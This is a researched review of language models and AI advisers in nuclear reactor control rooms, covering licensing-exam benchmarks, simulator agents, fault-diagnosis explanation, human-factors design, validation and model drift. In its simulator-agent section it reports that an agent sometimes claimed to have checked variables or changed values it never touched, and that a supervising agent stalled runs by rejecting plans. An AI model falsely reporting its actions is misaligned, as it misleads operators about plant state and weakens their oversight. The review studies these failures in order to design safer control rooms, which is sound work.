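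Hwang, Lee and Alam (2026) used a quite simple search in *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination*. They split handbooks into pieces and scored each piece by the words it shared with the question. The weight of a shared word is ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)), where N is the number of pieces and n is the number that contain the word. With 1,000 pieces, a word found in five of them counts about 7.5 times as much as a word found in half. But if the procedures for two units at one site differ only in a valve number, both will get almost the same score.

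Different errors enter at different points.

| Point of entry | Error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Wrong document | The passage comes from the other unit's procedure or an old revision |
| Instrument data | Stale data | The pressure has changed since the software read it |
| Figures | Misread chart | The model reads the wrong curve on a graph of pressure limits |
| Writing the answer | Invented step | The answer includes a check that is in no procedure |
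| Matching the answer to the plant | Right step at the wrong time | The step is in the procedure, but its conditions are not yet met |

A citation helps an operator catch an invented step, and sometimes a wrong document. It does nothing about stale data. If the pressure is falling by 2 psi a second and the answer takes 15 seconds, the answer describes a pressure 30 psi higher than the real one. (Someone could also plant misleading text in a document that the assistant retrieves, a danger that a later section covers.)

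A correct step recommended at the wrong time may be the hardest error to catch, because the cited page does contain the step. In one simulator's start-up procedure, operators fully withdraw rod banks A and B, move bank C to step 49 of 80, and only then dilute the neutron-absorbing boron in the cooling water. They also have to keep power from growing by much more than a factor of about 3.2 per minute. An answer that recommends dilution too early would cite the right page, and a program that checks only whether each command is within its permitted range would not catch the error.

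### The operator examination

Trainee reactor operators in the US took the NRC's Generic Fundamentals Examination until the NRC ended the programme in March 2022. Each paper had 50 four-option questions on reactor theory, thermodynamics and components such as pumps and valves. The pass mark was 80%, with no rounding up.

Hwang and colleagues used every March exam from 2015 to 2021, seven for pressurized water reactors and seven for boiling water reactors. That gave 697 usable questions, 136 of them with a figure. They tested one model, Google's 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4. Anyone can download it and run it on a single workstation with no network connection, which matters because plants often can't send their data to an outside company.

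The researchers tried to improve the model in two ways. They fine-tuned it (trained it further) on 3,577 questions from the NRC's question banks, each with a worked explanation by a stronger model. They also let it retrieve passages from US Department of Energy handbooks, split either into 1,000-character pieces or by section. In two versions, they added retrieved passages to the training questions too.

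| Version of the model | All questions | Text only | With a figure | Papers passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.9% | 47.2% | 71.3% | 0 of 14 |
| Original, retrieves pieces | 62.3% | 62.2% | 62.5% | 0 of 14 |
| Original, retrieves sections | 64.6% | 62.9% | 71.3% | 0 of 14 |
| Fine-tuned | 75.6% | 78.1% | 65.4% | 4 of 14 |
| Fine-tuned, retrieves pieces | 79.8% | 82.5% | 68.4% | 8 of 14 |
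| Fine-tuned, retrieves sections | 77.6% | 79.7% | 69.1% | 5 of 14 |
| Fine-tuned with passages, retrieves pieces | 77.5% | 79.5% | 69.1% | 5 of 14 |
| Fine-tuned with passages, retrieves sections | 75.5% | 78.8% | 61.8% | 4 of 14 |

Fine-tuning alone added 24 percentage points, and retrieval alone added 10 to 13. The best combination added 28, less than the sum of the separate gains, presumably because the handbooks and practice questions cover much of the same material.

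Eight passes out of 14 is about what we would expect from a borderline candidate. Someone with an 80% chance of getting each question right would pass a 50-question paper 58% of the time. To pass 95% of papers, the model would have to average about 87%. The researchers say the model comes close to an operator's command of the fundamentals but does not reliably reach it. They trained each version only once, so differences of two or three points between the fine-tuned versions may not mean much.

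Oddly, the original model did far better on questions with figures than on text-only ones, but after fine-tuning it did better on the text-only ones. The two groups contain different questions, so the experiment can't separate the difficulty of reading a figure from the difficulty of the subject. Still, the best version got almost a third of the figure questions wrong, so its score is a poor basis for letting it read plant diagrams.

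Retrieved passages also lowered the original model's score on figure questions by nearly 9 points when the search used short pieces. Training with passages left the model about 2 points worse than ordinary fine-tuning. The researchers suspect that the stronger model had written its explanations from different passages than the ones Gemma was given, which would have taught Gemma to make confident statements that its passages didn't support. If so, developers could unknowingly train an assistant to cite passages that don't support its claims.

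On the 2015 boiling water reactor exam, the best version scored 68%, about 11 points below its average for that reactor type. The original model scored only about 4 points below its own average. Hwang and colleagues conclude that the training questions probably lacked some of the exam's topics. An operator who asked about one of those topics might get no warning that the model was weaker there.

### What the score leaves out

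Human candidates had to pass this fundamentals exam and also took a written exam on their own plant and an operating test. The fundamentals exam has no questions on emergency procedures or the plant's operating rules, so even a perfect score would leave most of the control-room job untested.

The multiple-choice format also helps a model. Each question comes with four options, one of which is always right, whereas an operator asking about a falling pressure would not supply a list of possible answers. A blind guess succeeds a quarter of the time, so if the best version guessed blindly whenever it didn't know, it would have known the answer to about 73% of the questions, not 80%.

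An exam question contains the facts needed to answer it, and they don't change while the candidate reads. In a control room, operators have to notice which facts matter, doubt the ones that look wrong, and decide whether to act now or wait. Exam scoring also gives full marks for a right answer reached by wrong reasoning. An examiner can reasonably expect a person who passes to have ordinary skills that the exam doesn't test, such as noticing that a document is for the wrong reactor unit. Nobody has shown that a language model's passing score is evidence of the same skills.

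### An assistant on a test rig

Lim, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors*, connected OpenAI's GPT-4o to a live test rig at Texas A&M University. The rig has three connected coolant loops, electric heaters in place of a nuclear core, and a dummy control rod moved by a motor. Software reads the temperatures, pressures and flows, labels each value, adds a forecast from a digital twin and sends everything to GPT-4o with the operator's question. The version they tested did not search any documents.

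The paper includes one complete question and answer. The question was about the rig's present state, its future state and any risks. The rig was idle, and the forecast described the conditions it would reach if an operator asked for 1.89 kilowatts of electricity. (The rig generates no electricity; the software estimates the figure from the heat.)

The answer gave the correct forecast rod position and temperature limits, and rightly advised moving the rod gradually. But it treated the forecast as how the rig should already be behaving. It called the present power "significantly lower than expected" and said that the heaters were not working at the required level. The power was low only because nobody had yet requested any. In a control room, such an answer could send someone looking for a heater fault that didn't exist.

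The forecast was also flawed. It put electrical output at 1.10 kilowatts, 42% below demand. The software left the output figure out of the prompt, so the model could not point out the shortfall.

Lim and colleagues say the model advised moving the rod in 5% steps and holding for 30 seconds after each, but the printed answer doesn't include this advice. They also say the model flagged false readings, such as negative flows, but not how many they tried or how many it missed. They report no independent judge. They conclude that well-configured language models can be effective "digital advisors" in nuclear facilities, but one printed answer with a basic mistake in it is far too little evidence for that.

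### Agents that operate a simulator

A group at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute has let language models work the controls of a simulated small reactor. *Large language model agent for nuclear reactor operation assistance* (Lee, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes two experiments. One tested whether the agent could deal with an abnormal boron concentration, using a forecasting module and documents. The other tested whether it could write a new procedure modelled on an existing manual. The abstract presents the agent as a comprehensive approach to safer, cheaper automated operation, but it gives no number of trials or success rate and mentions no independent judge. Two experiments on a simulator are weak evidence that the agent would make operation safer or cheaper.

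In one of the group's conference papers, *LLM-Based Integrated Control Agent System for Nuclear Reactor*, Lee, Kim and Yu (2025) had a person and a language model each start up the simulated reactor ten times. The model was about 7% faster and much more consistent. Much of that consistency may have come from functions that developers had already written to carry out a series of operations on a single command, and a plain script might have done as well. Lee, Kim and Yu don't say whether the person was a trained operator.

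When the agent worked through a written procedure, it sometimes reported checking a variable or changing a value when it had done neither. It did so when the researchers repeated the instruction. These false reports are worse than an invented step in a written answer, because a crew that trusts them will be wrong about the plant's state. Conventional software can catch them fairly easily by comparing the agent's reports with a log of the commands it sent.

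In the third experiment, the researchers simulated a break in a steam line and told the agent to diagnose the reactor and, if it expected a shutdown, start cooling the reactor down. A separate neural network made the diagnosis, and the agent started the cool-down, which failed. The researchers attribute the failure to limits of the simulator. They describe the agent's behavior as autonomous decision-making, but they had told it what to look for and what to do about it. The neural network also recognized a healthy reactor only 98.4% of the time. If it checked once a minute, it would falsely report a malfunction about 23 times a day, and an agent with permission to act could respond to each report.

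*Empirical Evaluation of Single-Agent and Multi-Agent LLM Systems for Nuclear Reactor Control* (Cha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test. The researchers used GPT-4o to shut down and restart the simulated reactor, a task of 26 steps and 66 actions. One design gave the whole job to a single model, and the other divided it among a planner, a leader that approved or rejected each plan, and an executor. Each design had 100 trials, and software recorded the results.

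The single model had a completion rate of 66.12%, and the team of three had 78.46%. The paper defines completion rate as the percentage of successful scenarios, but 100 trials can only give whole percentages. Both figures would fit the average share of the 26 steps completed, which would mean 1,719 and 2,040 of the 2,600 steps across 100 trials. If that is how the rate was calculated, the share of complete restarts could be much lower.

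Most failures came after step 13, as the reactor approached a self-sustaining reaction and then raised power. The single model tended to lose track of conditions it had retrieved earlier, which can lead to a correct step at the wrong time. In the team, the leader stopped some bad plans, but sometimes it kept rejecting them until the run stalled. A stalled run is safer than a wrong action, though it can leave a reactor halfway through a restart. The planner and leader used the same underlying model, so they may well make the same mistakes.

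Long procedures need very reliable steps. If each of the 66 actions had an independent 99% chance of being right, the agent would complete all of them only about 52% of the time. To succeed in 95% of runs, each action would need about a 99.92% chance of being right.

### Explaining a diagnosis from another system

A language model can still be useful when another program diagnoses the fault. In *Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems*, Dave, Nguyen and Vilim (2024) used PRO-AID for the diagnosis, an Argonne National Laboratory program that uses equations for the conservation of mass, momentum and energy. Each equation links several sensor readings. If its two sides differ by more than noise would explain, a sensor or a piece of equipment in that equation has probably failed.

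The researchers tested the system on a loop that purifies liquid sodium. Staff added a false 10 °C to the reading of one thermocouple, and about a minute later five equations no longer balanced. All five used both that thermocouple and the same flow meter, so the equations that still balanced were needed to tell which instrument was at fault. PRO-AID stores the pattern that each fault should produce, and only the pattern for the thermocouple fault matched.

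The language model, GPT-4, received the list of sensors, the pattern for each fault and the current results. It named the faulty thermocouple and explained that the other faults would have produced different patterns. An operator can check such an explanation against the equations, and conventional software could check that every fault and sensor it names is on PRO-AID's list.

The test covered one fault, and the paper prints four queries. No operators took part, and no independent judge scored the answers. When asked about a healthy thermocouple, the model described its readings as rising and becoming less consistent, then concluded that it was operating normally. The conclusion was correct, but the stated evidence hardly supports it. The researchers also didn't test what happens when PRO-AID is wrong. In that case, a fluent explanation could make the wrong diagnosis more convincing, which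 is the over-reliance problem described in the previous section.

How independent the diagnosis is from the language model depends on who builds the diagnostic structure. *Complex System Diagnostics Using a Knowledge Graph-Informed and Large Language Model-Enhanced Framework* (2025), which includes a nuclear example, uses a language model both to build that structure from technical documents and to answer questions about it. This saves engineers much of the modelling work. But if the model misreads a document while building the structure, it will accurately explain a faulty diagnosis, so engineers would have to check the structure itself.

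### Looking inside a model

Some researchers hope to verify a language model by examining its internal calculations. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LoRA-Adapted Language Models for Nuclear Reactor Safety Applications*, Lee (2025) fine-tuned a small model, the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3, on questions and answers about boiling water reactors. He compared the neurons in one late layer before and after this training and picked the six whose average activity had changed most. He then set their outputs to zero and measured the effect on the model's answers.

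The measure was BLEU, which scores an answer from 0 to 1 by how many word sequences it shares with a reference answer. Fine-tuning raised the average score from 0.027 to 0.150. Silencing all six neurons lowered it to 0.139, a small but statistically significant drop, so more than 90% of the gain from fine-tuning remained.

BLEU also doesn't measure truth, as the paper acknowledges. If the reference answer is "Close the second valve and check that the pressure has stopped falling", an otherwise identical answer that begins with "Open" scores about 0.90. Fine-tuning cut the average answer from 71 words to 23, so part of the improvement may reflect a style closer to the reference answers.

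The experiment shows that these neurons affect the model's wording, but not that they hold its knowledge of reactors. To show that, Lee would at least have needed to silence six randomly chosen neurons and find a smaller effect, and the paper reports no such comparison. He also assigns individual neurons roles such as "procedural logic", based on a few changed answers. These roles are still hypotheses, and the paper's proposed route to "nuclear-grade" assurance depends on them. An operator couldn't yet use a display of active neurons to tell whether an answer was safe to follow.

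### Three roles for a language model

Most of these tests used models that were old by late 2026. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and GPT-4o from 2024, and the Gemma models are small enough to run on local hardware. The strongest models of late 2026 would probably do better on the examination, read figures more accurately and lose track of fewer conditions. But a better model can't correct a reading that changed after the software sent it, or detect a newer revision that the search program never found. Plants that have to keep their data on site may be unable to use the strongest models.

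What a person can check an answer against depends less on the model's age than on the role it has.

| | Search with citations | Explaining another system's diagnosis | Free diagnosis or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chooses | What to quote and summarize | How to word the explanation | What is wrong or what to do |
| A person can check it against | The cited page | The other system's results | The instruments and the crew's own judgement |
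| Hardest error to catch | A relevant page that the search missed | A convincing account of a wrong diagnosis | A plausible step at the wrong time |
| Evidence | Use by engineers, few measurements | One sensor fault, four printed queries | Simulator runs with frequent failures |

Search is the easiest role to justify, and plants already use language models for it outside the control room, as with NIVA. Texas A&M researchers developed RADIANT-LLM to find nuclear information, and one of them says in Texas A&M Engineering's *Accelerating nuclear engineering research with AI* (2026) that the user then just needs to verify it. That is reasonable for an engineer with a few hours, but a control-room crew with only a minute may not manage it. The check matters because the models make real errors. *Exploring the Capabilities of the Frontier Large Language Models for Nuclear Energy* (Almeldein, Alnaggar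 and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-day workshop at Oak Ridge National Laboratory where 14 teams tried several language models on research problems. It reports that the models were good at summarizing literature but produced some wrong citations and incorrect values.

Using a language model to explain a diagnosis could suit a control room better than using it to make one, because the diagnosis would come from PRO-AID's equations, which engineers can test separately. The language model could then fail without changing the diagnosis, and the screen could show PRO-AID's result beside the model's text. A useful next experiment would test whether the explanation helps operators reject a wrong diagnosis.

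The published tests do not justify giving a model access to real controls for open-ended diagnosis and action. An operator could approve each step, as in the Korean procedure test, but would have to know the right step to catch a wrong one. Approval therefore protects the plant only if the operator works out each step, in which case the model saves little effort.

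## How should a control room with AI be designed and tested?

An operator who approves an AI's recommendations protects the plant only if the job allows the operator to check them properly. In the United States, NRC staff review the design of control-room jobs with the NRC's *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model*, a 2012 guide usually called NUREG-0711. It divides human factors engineering into twelve elements, from managing the programme to monitoring the staff of a running plant. The guide isn't legally binding. It predates today's language models, but it covers advanced automation and computer-based procedures, so most of its criteria also fit an AI adviser.

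Suppose a pressurized water reactor is losing coolant. The water may be escaping through a broken pipe into the containment building, or through a broken tube in a steam generator, where hot reactor water boils a separate supply of water for the turbine. The two leaks need different procedures, and an AI recommends which procedure the crew should use next. In this case a tube has broken, but the radiation monitor that would normally reveal the leak has failed, and the AI recommends the procedure for a broken pipe.

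The NRC uses the same double failure, without the AI, as an example of a problem that operators may not be able to diagnose by following procedures. The remaining signs are slight changes in pressure and level, which could have other causes.

### Past experience and the division of work

Designers first review how similar plants have performed. If they want technology that those plants never had, the NRC expects them to look at other facilities that use it. For an AI adviser, that would probably mean hospitals, cockpits and chemical plants, because there is so little experience with AI in nuclear control rooms. Designers also interview operators and look for notes and memory aids stuck on the old panels, since these show what the original design lacked.

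Next, they divide the work between people and machines. The NRC guide describes five levels of automation, which could apply to the leak as follows.

| Level | In the example |
|---|---|
| Manual | The crew chooses the procedure without the AI |
| Shared operation | The AI lists the procedures that fit the readings, and the crew chooses |
| Operation by consent | The AI starts its chosen procedure when the supervisor agrees |
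| Operation by exception | The AI starts the procedure itself, except in situations reserved for the crew |
| Fully automatic | The AI chooses the procedure and carries it out |

A task is a good candidate for automation if it must be done within seconds, very precisely or repeatedly. It should stay with people if it needs judgement or if doing it helps them understand the state of the plant. Choosing a procedure for a leak takes minutes and much judgement, which suggests shared operation.

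Giving a task to a machine also creates work for the person who watches the machine. CNSC, ONR and NRC consider this especially important for AI, because nobody yet has a reliable way to identify its limitations and faults. Designers also have to consider each person's total workload. If the supervisor already reads the emergency procedure aloud and talks to people outside the control room, checking the AI as well may be too much work.

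Bye warns that designers in technology-driven projects have often considered the human role last. If a plant will rely on human oversight, he wants that role included in the design from the beginning. The IAEA likewise recommends deciding before development starts how much oversight an AI system will have.

### What oversight needs in practice

The IAEA distinguishes people "in the loop", who take part in each decision, from people "on the loop", who supervise and can step in. But being in the loop doesn't necessarily enable someone to catch a mistake. Bye asks whether there can be "human oversight without human insight". For the crew in the example, there clearly can't, because they can overrule the AI only if they have some reason to suspect a broken tube.

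They therefore need information that doesn't come through the AI. Both the crew and the AI have lost the radiation monitor, but the crew can still compare the water levels in the steam generators, and an unexplained rise in one of them suggests a broken tube. If the main screen shows only the readings the AI selects as relevant, the crew may never see that rise. The NRC already expects control rooms to have displays and manual controls for critical safety functions that are independent of the normal instrumentation and control system and different from it. If the AI has no part in selecting or processing what those displays show, it can't mislead the crew through them.

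The crew also needs the authority to reject the AI's advice during an event, and the supervisor should be able to do so without asking anyone or writing a justification. Supervisors will be less willing to do this if managers later treat every refusal of correct advice as an error. CNSC, ONR and NRC point out that when a person and a machine share decisions, the person may or may not be responsible for what the machine does. The plant has to define that responsibility in writing before an event such as a leak occurs.

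Refusing also helps only if the crew can then manage without the AI, which requires skills they may seldom practise. The three regulators suggest keeping a minimum level of qualification for jobs that AI supports. Finally, the crew needs enough time to notice a mistake and recover from it.

### A time budget

Designers break each task into steps and list the information, controls and people it needs. For the most important actions, the NRC has them compare the time available with the time required. They calculate the time available from how the plant would behave in the accident, and work out the time required from a documented sequence of steps. This sequence includes thinking as well as turning switches, and uses only equipment that would still work.

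If, for example, the calculation shows that the crew has 30 minutes to stop the leak before the damaged steam generator overfills, the time budget might look like this.

| Step | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Detect the leak | 3 |
| Diagnose it and agree on a procedure, with the AI's help | 5 |
| Carry out the correct procedure | 12 |
| Total if the advice is right | 20 |
| Follow the wrong procedure until something looks odd | 4 |
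| Diagnose the leak again without the AI | 5 |
| Undo the wrong actions | 3 |
| Total if the advice is wrong | 32 |

The crew finishes ten minutes early when the AI's advice is correct and two minutes late when it is wrong. An analyst who studied only the AI's normal operation would approve the design. The NRC's criteria guard against this mistake by including the tasks of recognizing failed automation and switching to a backup.

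One remedy is to have the crew spend a minute comparing steam generator levels before it opens any procedure. If this reveals the error, the crew goes straight to a new diagnosis and finishes in 26 minutes. The check makes a late finish less likely, but a crew that misreads the levels still takes 33 minutes, no less than it would without the check.

A second remedy is a conventional control that moves several valves on one command. If it cuts the 12 minutes of action to 6, even the crew that misread the levels finishes in 27 minutes on average. But if crews' times vary with a standard deviation of 3 minutes, about one in six will still take more than 30. The NRC therefore expects designers to add a margin to the time required and explain why it is big enough.

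The time budget can also show whether the AI is worth using for this task. Suppose a crew without it takes 8 minutes to make the diagnosis instead of 5. That crew finishes in 23 minutes every time, well within the limit. The AI would save three minutes that the plant doesn't need, and would introduce a new way to miss the deadline. If the limit were 22 minutes, there would be a much better reason to use the AI, because an unaided crew would be too slow. But the plant would then depend on the AI to meet the limit, and would need much stronger evidence that its advice is reliable.

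### Displaying doubt

The NRC's *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* gives separate criteria for the details of screens and controls. With an AI adviser, designers must also decide how to show that it may be wrong. CNSC, ONR and NRC suggest that plants may need displays of uncertainty and alarms for questionable performance.

A percentage beside the recommended procedure gives the crew little to act on. The screen would be more useful if it showed that both a broken pipe and a broken tube fit the readings, that the radiation monitor isn't responding, and that the crew could use the steam generator levels to tell the two leaks apart. Conventional software can report the unresponsive monitor, so that warning doesn't have to depend on the AI's judgement.

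The time budget also shows when a check is worthwhile. Comparing the levels takes one minute and can save seven (four spent in the wrong procedure and three spent undoing it). On average, the check therefore saves time if the chance of wrong advice is above one in seven, or about 14%. For this leak, however, the crew should make the check even if the AI appears 99% sure, because an extra minute is harmless when they have ten to spare and an undetected error breaks the limit.

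### Handing over in both directions

An AI that only recommends procedures doesn't control the plant, but the crew may come to rely on it to track their progress. When it stops working, they need to know which procedure and step they have reached, what they have done and what is left to do. A conventional log of commands to valves and pumps is a better source for this than the AI's own account, since language models in simulator tests have reported actions they never took. One person should then say aloud that the crew has taken over, so that two operators don't each assume the other is following the procedure.

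Going back to the AI can be just as risky, because its information about the event may be out of date. While it was out of use, the crew may have opened a valve by hand or moved to another procedure. Before the supervisor uses it again, the AI should display the plant's state and the current procedure step, and an operator should compare these with the log. It shouldn't resume automatically when a connection is restored. If the crew rejects its advice, it shouldn't repeat that advice unless a reading has changed.

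CNSC, ONR and NRC ask designers to decide who or what will recognize that a person needs to intervene, and when control can return to the AI. US guidance does not yet settle all of this. According to the trade journal NEI Magazine, a review for the NRC found it unclear whether AI systems should have handover switches.

The AI may also fail without warning during an event. Suppose its screen freezes ten minutes into the leak. The old recommendation stays on display and looks normal. A separate timer can blank the recommendation and sound an alarm if the AI hasn't updated for several seconds.

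The crew needs a backup if the AI fails. According to the NRC, designers have to work out how people will detect degraded equipment, which backup they will use and how they will switch to it. Designers also have to consider where operators will put paper procedures. A crew that has been following the procedure on paper loses only the AI's advice, but if the procedure was only on the AI's screen, the crew also loses its place in it.

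### Procedures and training

Each emergency procedure has clearly stated entry conditions, so conventional software could block a recommendation to use any procedure whose conditions the plant doesn't meet. This would stop some gross errors, but probably not the one in the example, because a broken pipe and a broken tube both make the reactor's pressure fall.

The NRC wants operators to learn how and why their instruments and displays can fail, how each failure affects their tasks, and how to switch smoothly to a backup. It also wants trainees to master simple skills before harder ones that build on them. This suggests that trainees should learn to diagnose leaks unaided before they use an AI adviser. Otherwise they may have no skill to fall back on if the AI fails.

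In an existing plant, habits that worked for experienced crews on the old equipment can interfere with their use of the new equipment. If old and new displays remain side by side, the plant has to show that people can switch between them without performing worse.

### Testing with real crews

Designers first verify that the screens supply everything the task analysis calls for, without clutter, and follow the guidelines. Crews then work through whole events on a simulator of the finished control room, a step called integrated system validation. The simulator must closely match the plant, including its lighting, noise and delays, so an AI that will take 15 seconds to answer in the plant must also take 15 seconds in the test.

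The NRC also wants the validation to be independent, so people who designed the control room may not run it. The crews should resemble the plant's real operators. They may not include designers or people from earlier evaluations, and the plant may not pick crews because they perform well.

The choice of scenarios largely determines what the test can reveal. The NRC guide warns against choosing mostly textbook accidents or events that should end well, and calls for some situations that provoke mistakes. For an AI adviser, the scenarios would need to include at least the following.

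| Advice | Event in the simulator | Acceptable response |
|---|---|---|
| Right | The AI recommends the broken-tube procedure | The crew makes its usual check and follows the advice |
| Right but surprising | The AI recommends it before the crew sees any sign of a broken tube | The crew looks for evidence and then accepts |
| Wrong | The AI recommends the broken-pipe procedure | The crew rejects it in time to stop the leak |
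| Late | The correct advice arrives after the crew has started the correct procedure | The crew carries on without starting again |
| Missing | The AI stops in the tenth minute | The crew continues with its backup |

Without the first two rows, a crew that rejected all of the AI's advice would pass. Some scenarios should also combine wrong advice with a failed instrument or a heavy workload, because when several things happen at once, the AI is more likely to be wrong and the crew is less likely to notice.

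A realistic level of trust is hard to create in a simulator. If the AI is wrong in four scenarios out of ten, crews will soon doubt everything it recommends. The NRC expects participants to train until their performance has levelled off. With an AI that is right 99% of the time, crews would need to receive a long run of good advice before the first error. Even then, they may be unusually alert because they know they are being watched. The test will therefore tend to overstate how often crews catch errors in normal operation.

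### Pass criteria and the number of crews

Some measurements determine whether the design passes, and others help to explain why. For the leak, the design might fail if a crew takes more than 30 minutes or if wrong advice leads it to do something it can't undo. Measuring the crew's workload and awareness of the plant's state could help to explain the result.

The limit for passing a test can come from an engineering calculation, expert judgement or the performance of existing control rooms. Using existing performance allows a particularly useful test, in which comparable crews handle the same leak with and without the AI. If crews given wrong advice do much worse than crews given none, the plant can weigh that loss against the benefit of correct advice. Designers have to resolve every failure to meet a pass criterion before the NRC's staff will accept the design.

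Passing a simulator test is weak evidence that crews will rarely follow wrong advice. Suppose six crews each face two scenarios with wrong advice, and none of them follows it. If the 12 trials are independent, the true rate of following wrong advice could still be as high as 22%, with 95% confidence. If each crew behaves the same way both times, there are effectively only six trials and the limit rises to 39%. Showing a rate below 1% with the same confidence would take 299 trials without a failure, or about 600 hours of simulator time at two hours per trial.

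A validation test with six crews is much better at finding common flaws than rare ones. If a confusing screen misleads 30% of crews, there is an 88% chance that it will mislead at least one of the six. If a flaw misleads 2% of crews, that chance is only 11%. An owner can reasonably use validation to remove bad designs, but can't use it to claim that crews will almost never follow wrong advice.

The NRC also expects plants to monitor human performance from the first fuel loading through the rest of their working lives. Plants with an AI adviser could do this during regular simulator training. If ten crews each face four planted errors a year and catch 28 of the 40, a fall to 16 the next year is very unlikely to be due to chance. CNSC, ONR and NRC suggest that such findings could lead a plant to return a function from the AI to people.

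### Can analysts score the crew and the AI separately?

Human reliability analysis estimates how likely people are to fail at a task, so that a plant's risk study can include human errors. Many methods start with a basic failure probability for a type of task and adjust it for factors such as time pressure, training and the quality of displays. The results help designers find the human actions that matter most. Validation then tests the assumptions behind the analysis.

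Bye thinks analysts can still use most modern methods, because those methods start from the human. Analysts have to include the new kinds of failure that digital equipment and automation can create. But he suspects that AI may add no others, since the person's role matters, not how engineers built the technology. He leaves open whether analysts can treat the AI by itself or should analyse it and the crew as one system.

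A simple calculation helps to answer it. Let a be the chance that the AI's advice is wrong, b the chance that the crew follows wrong advice, and c the chance that the crew goes wrong although the advice is right. The total chance of failure is:

P = ab + (1 − a)c

Tests of the AI can estimate a, and existing methods can probably estimate c. But b depends on both the AI and the crew, because it varies with how convincing the bad advice is and how much the crew has come to trust its source. Hardly any nuclear data exist for b.

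The values of a and b also tend to rise together. Suppose 95% of leaks are ordinary, and in these the AI is wrong 0.5% of the time and the crew follows 10% of the wrong advice. In the other 5%, which are unfamiliar, the AI is wrong 20% of the time and the crew follows 60% of the wrong advice. The crew then follows wrong advice in about one leak in 150. Averaging a and b separately over all leaks and multiplying the averages would give about one in 540.

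Analysts can thus keep their existing methods, but they can't score the crew and the AI in isolation and multiply the results. At a minimum, they have to divide events into types and estimate both numbers for each type. Relatedly, the IAEA recommends that evaluations of an AI system take its user's performance into account whenever people are integral to its operation.

### Fewer operators for more reactors

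Owners may hope that an AI adviser will let them run a plant with fewer people. The NRC wants them to base staffing on the task analysis, including the time and workload of each task, and wants validation to include the smallest permitted crew. US regulations have also long set minimum numbers. They require at least two senior operators and two other licensed operators for a single running reactor, and the standard staffing table has no entry for more than two reactors in one control room. Owners can ask for an exemption.

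In 2021 the NRC accepted a plan from NuScale, a US reactor designer, for three licensed operators to run up to 12 small reactors from one control room. The NRC's 2024 proposal for Part 53, a separate set of rules for advanced reactors, would let applicants justify their own staffing plans. The agency has been rewriting its rules more widely in 2026, so new applicants may face different requirements.

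The hardest case for a shared crew is trouble at several reactors at once. Suppose three operators look after six reactors, and each reactor that trips needs one operator's full attention for ten minutes. The crew can handle one trip, but if a grid disturbance trips all six, three reactors have to wait. The wait may be safe if the reactors can cool themselves for hours, but it is much harder to justify if each has a 30-minute limit.

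An AI could look after reactors that are waiting for an operator's attention, but the plant would then depend on it to do a crew member's work. A grid disturbance that affects every reactor might also put the AI outside its training range or cut off its power. Validation should therefore include a scenario in which the smallest crew handles problems at every reactor at once without the AI. It should also test whether operators notice when the AI recommends the right procedure for the wrong reactor.

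With remote operation, the connection can also fail, leaving the crew unable to monitor the plant or overrule an AI on site. A remote crew in sole charge of a power reactor would have a much bigger job than the researchers in Idaho who remotely moved one weak control rod at Purdue.

The NRC counts the time needed to call in extra staff as part of the time required for an action. If the nearest operator is 45 minutes from the site, a leak that must be stopped within 30 minutes has no human backup. Conventional automatic equipment would have to stop the leak, or the reactor would have to stay safe without any action until somebody arrived.

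## What happens when the model, the plant or an attacker changes something?

A regulator or plant owner accepts one version of a learned component for one job in one setting, based on tests of that version's network weights under conditions from a particular plant. If somebody retrains the network, replaces a pump or falsifies a reading, those test results may no longer apply.

CNSC, ONR and NRC give the example of a computer-vision program that detects fires in an auxiliary building with no safety role. An owner might want to reuse it in a room full of safety equipment, but the program may perform differently there because nobody trained or tested it for that room.

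The model can even change before the plant installs it. The IAEA notes that developers sometimes compress a finished model to run on smaller hardware, for example by storing its numbers with fewer digits. The compressed model can give slightly different answers, so testers need to check the version that the plant will install.

### When the plant moves away from the model

Suppose engineers train a model to estimate the flow through a cooling pump from the power its motor draws. At normal speed, the motor draws 200 kilowatts and the pump moves 1,000 kilograms of water a second. When the speed varies, power rises roughly with the cube of the flow, but a straight line fits well over the training range of 180 to 220 kilowatts. The model therefore adds 1.67 kilograms a second to its estimate for each extra kilowatt. The table shows three later changes.

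| Change | Power reading (kW) | Model's estimate (kg/s) | True flow (kg/s) | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators run the pump much more slowly | 100 | 833 | 794 | Add records of slow running |
| Technicians fit a more efficient pump | 185 | 975 | 1,000 | Discard the old pump's records and retrain |
| The power meter ages and reads 5% low | 190 | 983 | 1,000 | Calibrate the meter and leave the model alone |

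Slow running is an example of what CNSC, ONR and NRC call data drift, in which the training data no longer represent the data in operation. The physics hasn't changed and the old records are still correct, but they cover too little of the plant's current operation.

The new pump causes model drift, meaning that the model no longer represents the equipment it is supposed to. The old records are now misleading, and a model trained on a mix of old and new records would fit neither pump. A check for unfamiliar inputs would give no warning, because 185 kilowatts is inside the training range.

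The aged meter produces much the same symptom as the new pump, but retraining would teach the model to treat a faulty instrument as normal. Engineers therefore have to find the cause of an error before they collect new data.

New fuel can cause both kinds of drift. A new design may give the fuel-planning models for boiling water reactors unfamiliar inputs, and it may also change the physics-code errors that the models are meant to correct. The IAEA gives an example of drift in text, in which a model that ranks condition reports becomes less accurate as staff leave and their replacements write differently.

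A model that keeps learning in service can learn to treat a fault as normal. If a detector compares each reading with the average of the previous 30 days, and a sensor drifts by 0.01% a day, the difference stays at about 0.16%, even after a year, when the sensor is wrong by 3.65%. The IAEA warns that models that train themselves can get caught in this kind of feedback loop, and wants people involved.

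### What monitoring misses

Plant staff can monitor a model's inputs, its outputs and, if the right answers later become known, its errors. For example, each month they could check 100 randomly chosen condition reports that a model has ranked. Suppose the model normally gets 5% wrong and staff investigate when they find ten or more errors in a month's sample. If the error rate stayed at 5%, they would investigate unnecessarily about once every three years. If it doubled to 10%, they would have a 55% chance of noticing in the first month, and would notice after about two months on average.

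This works because condition reports arrive every day. Suppose instead that a fault classifier missed 1% of small leaks before a change to the plant and misses half of them now. If the plant has one small leak every 20 years, its records will probably show nothing wrong for decades.

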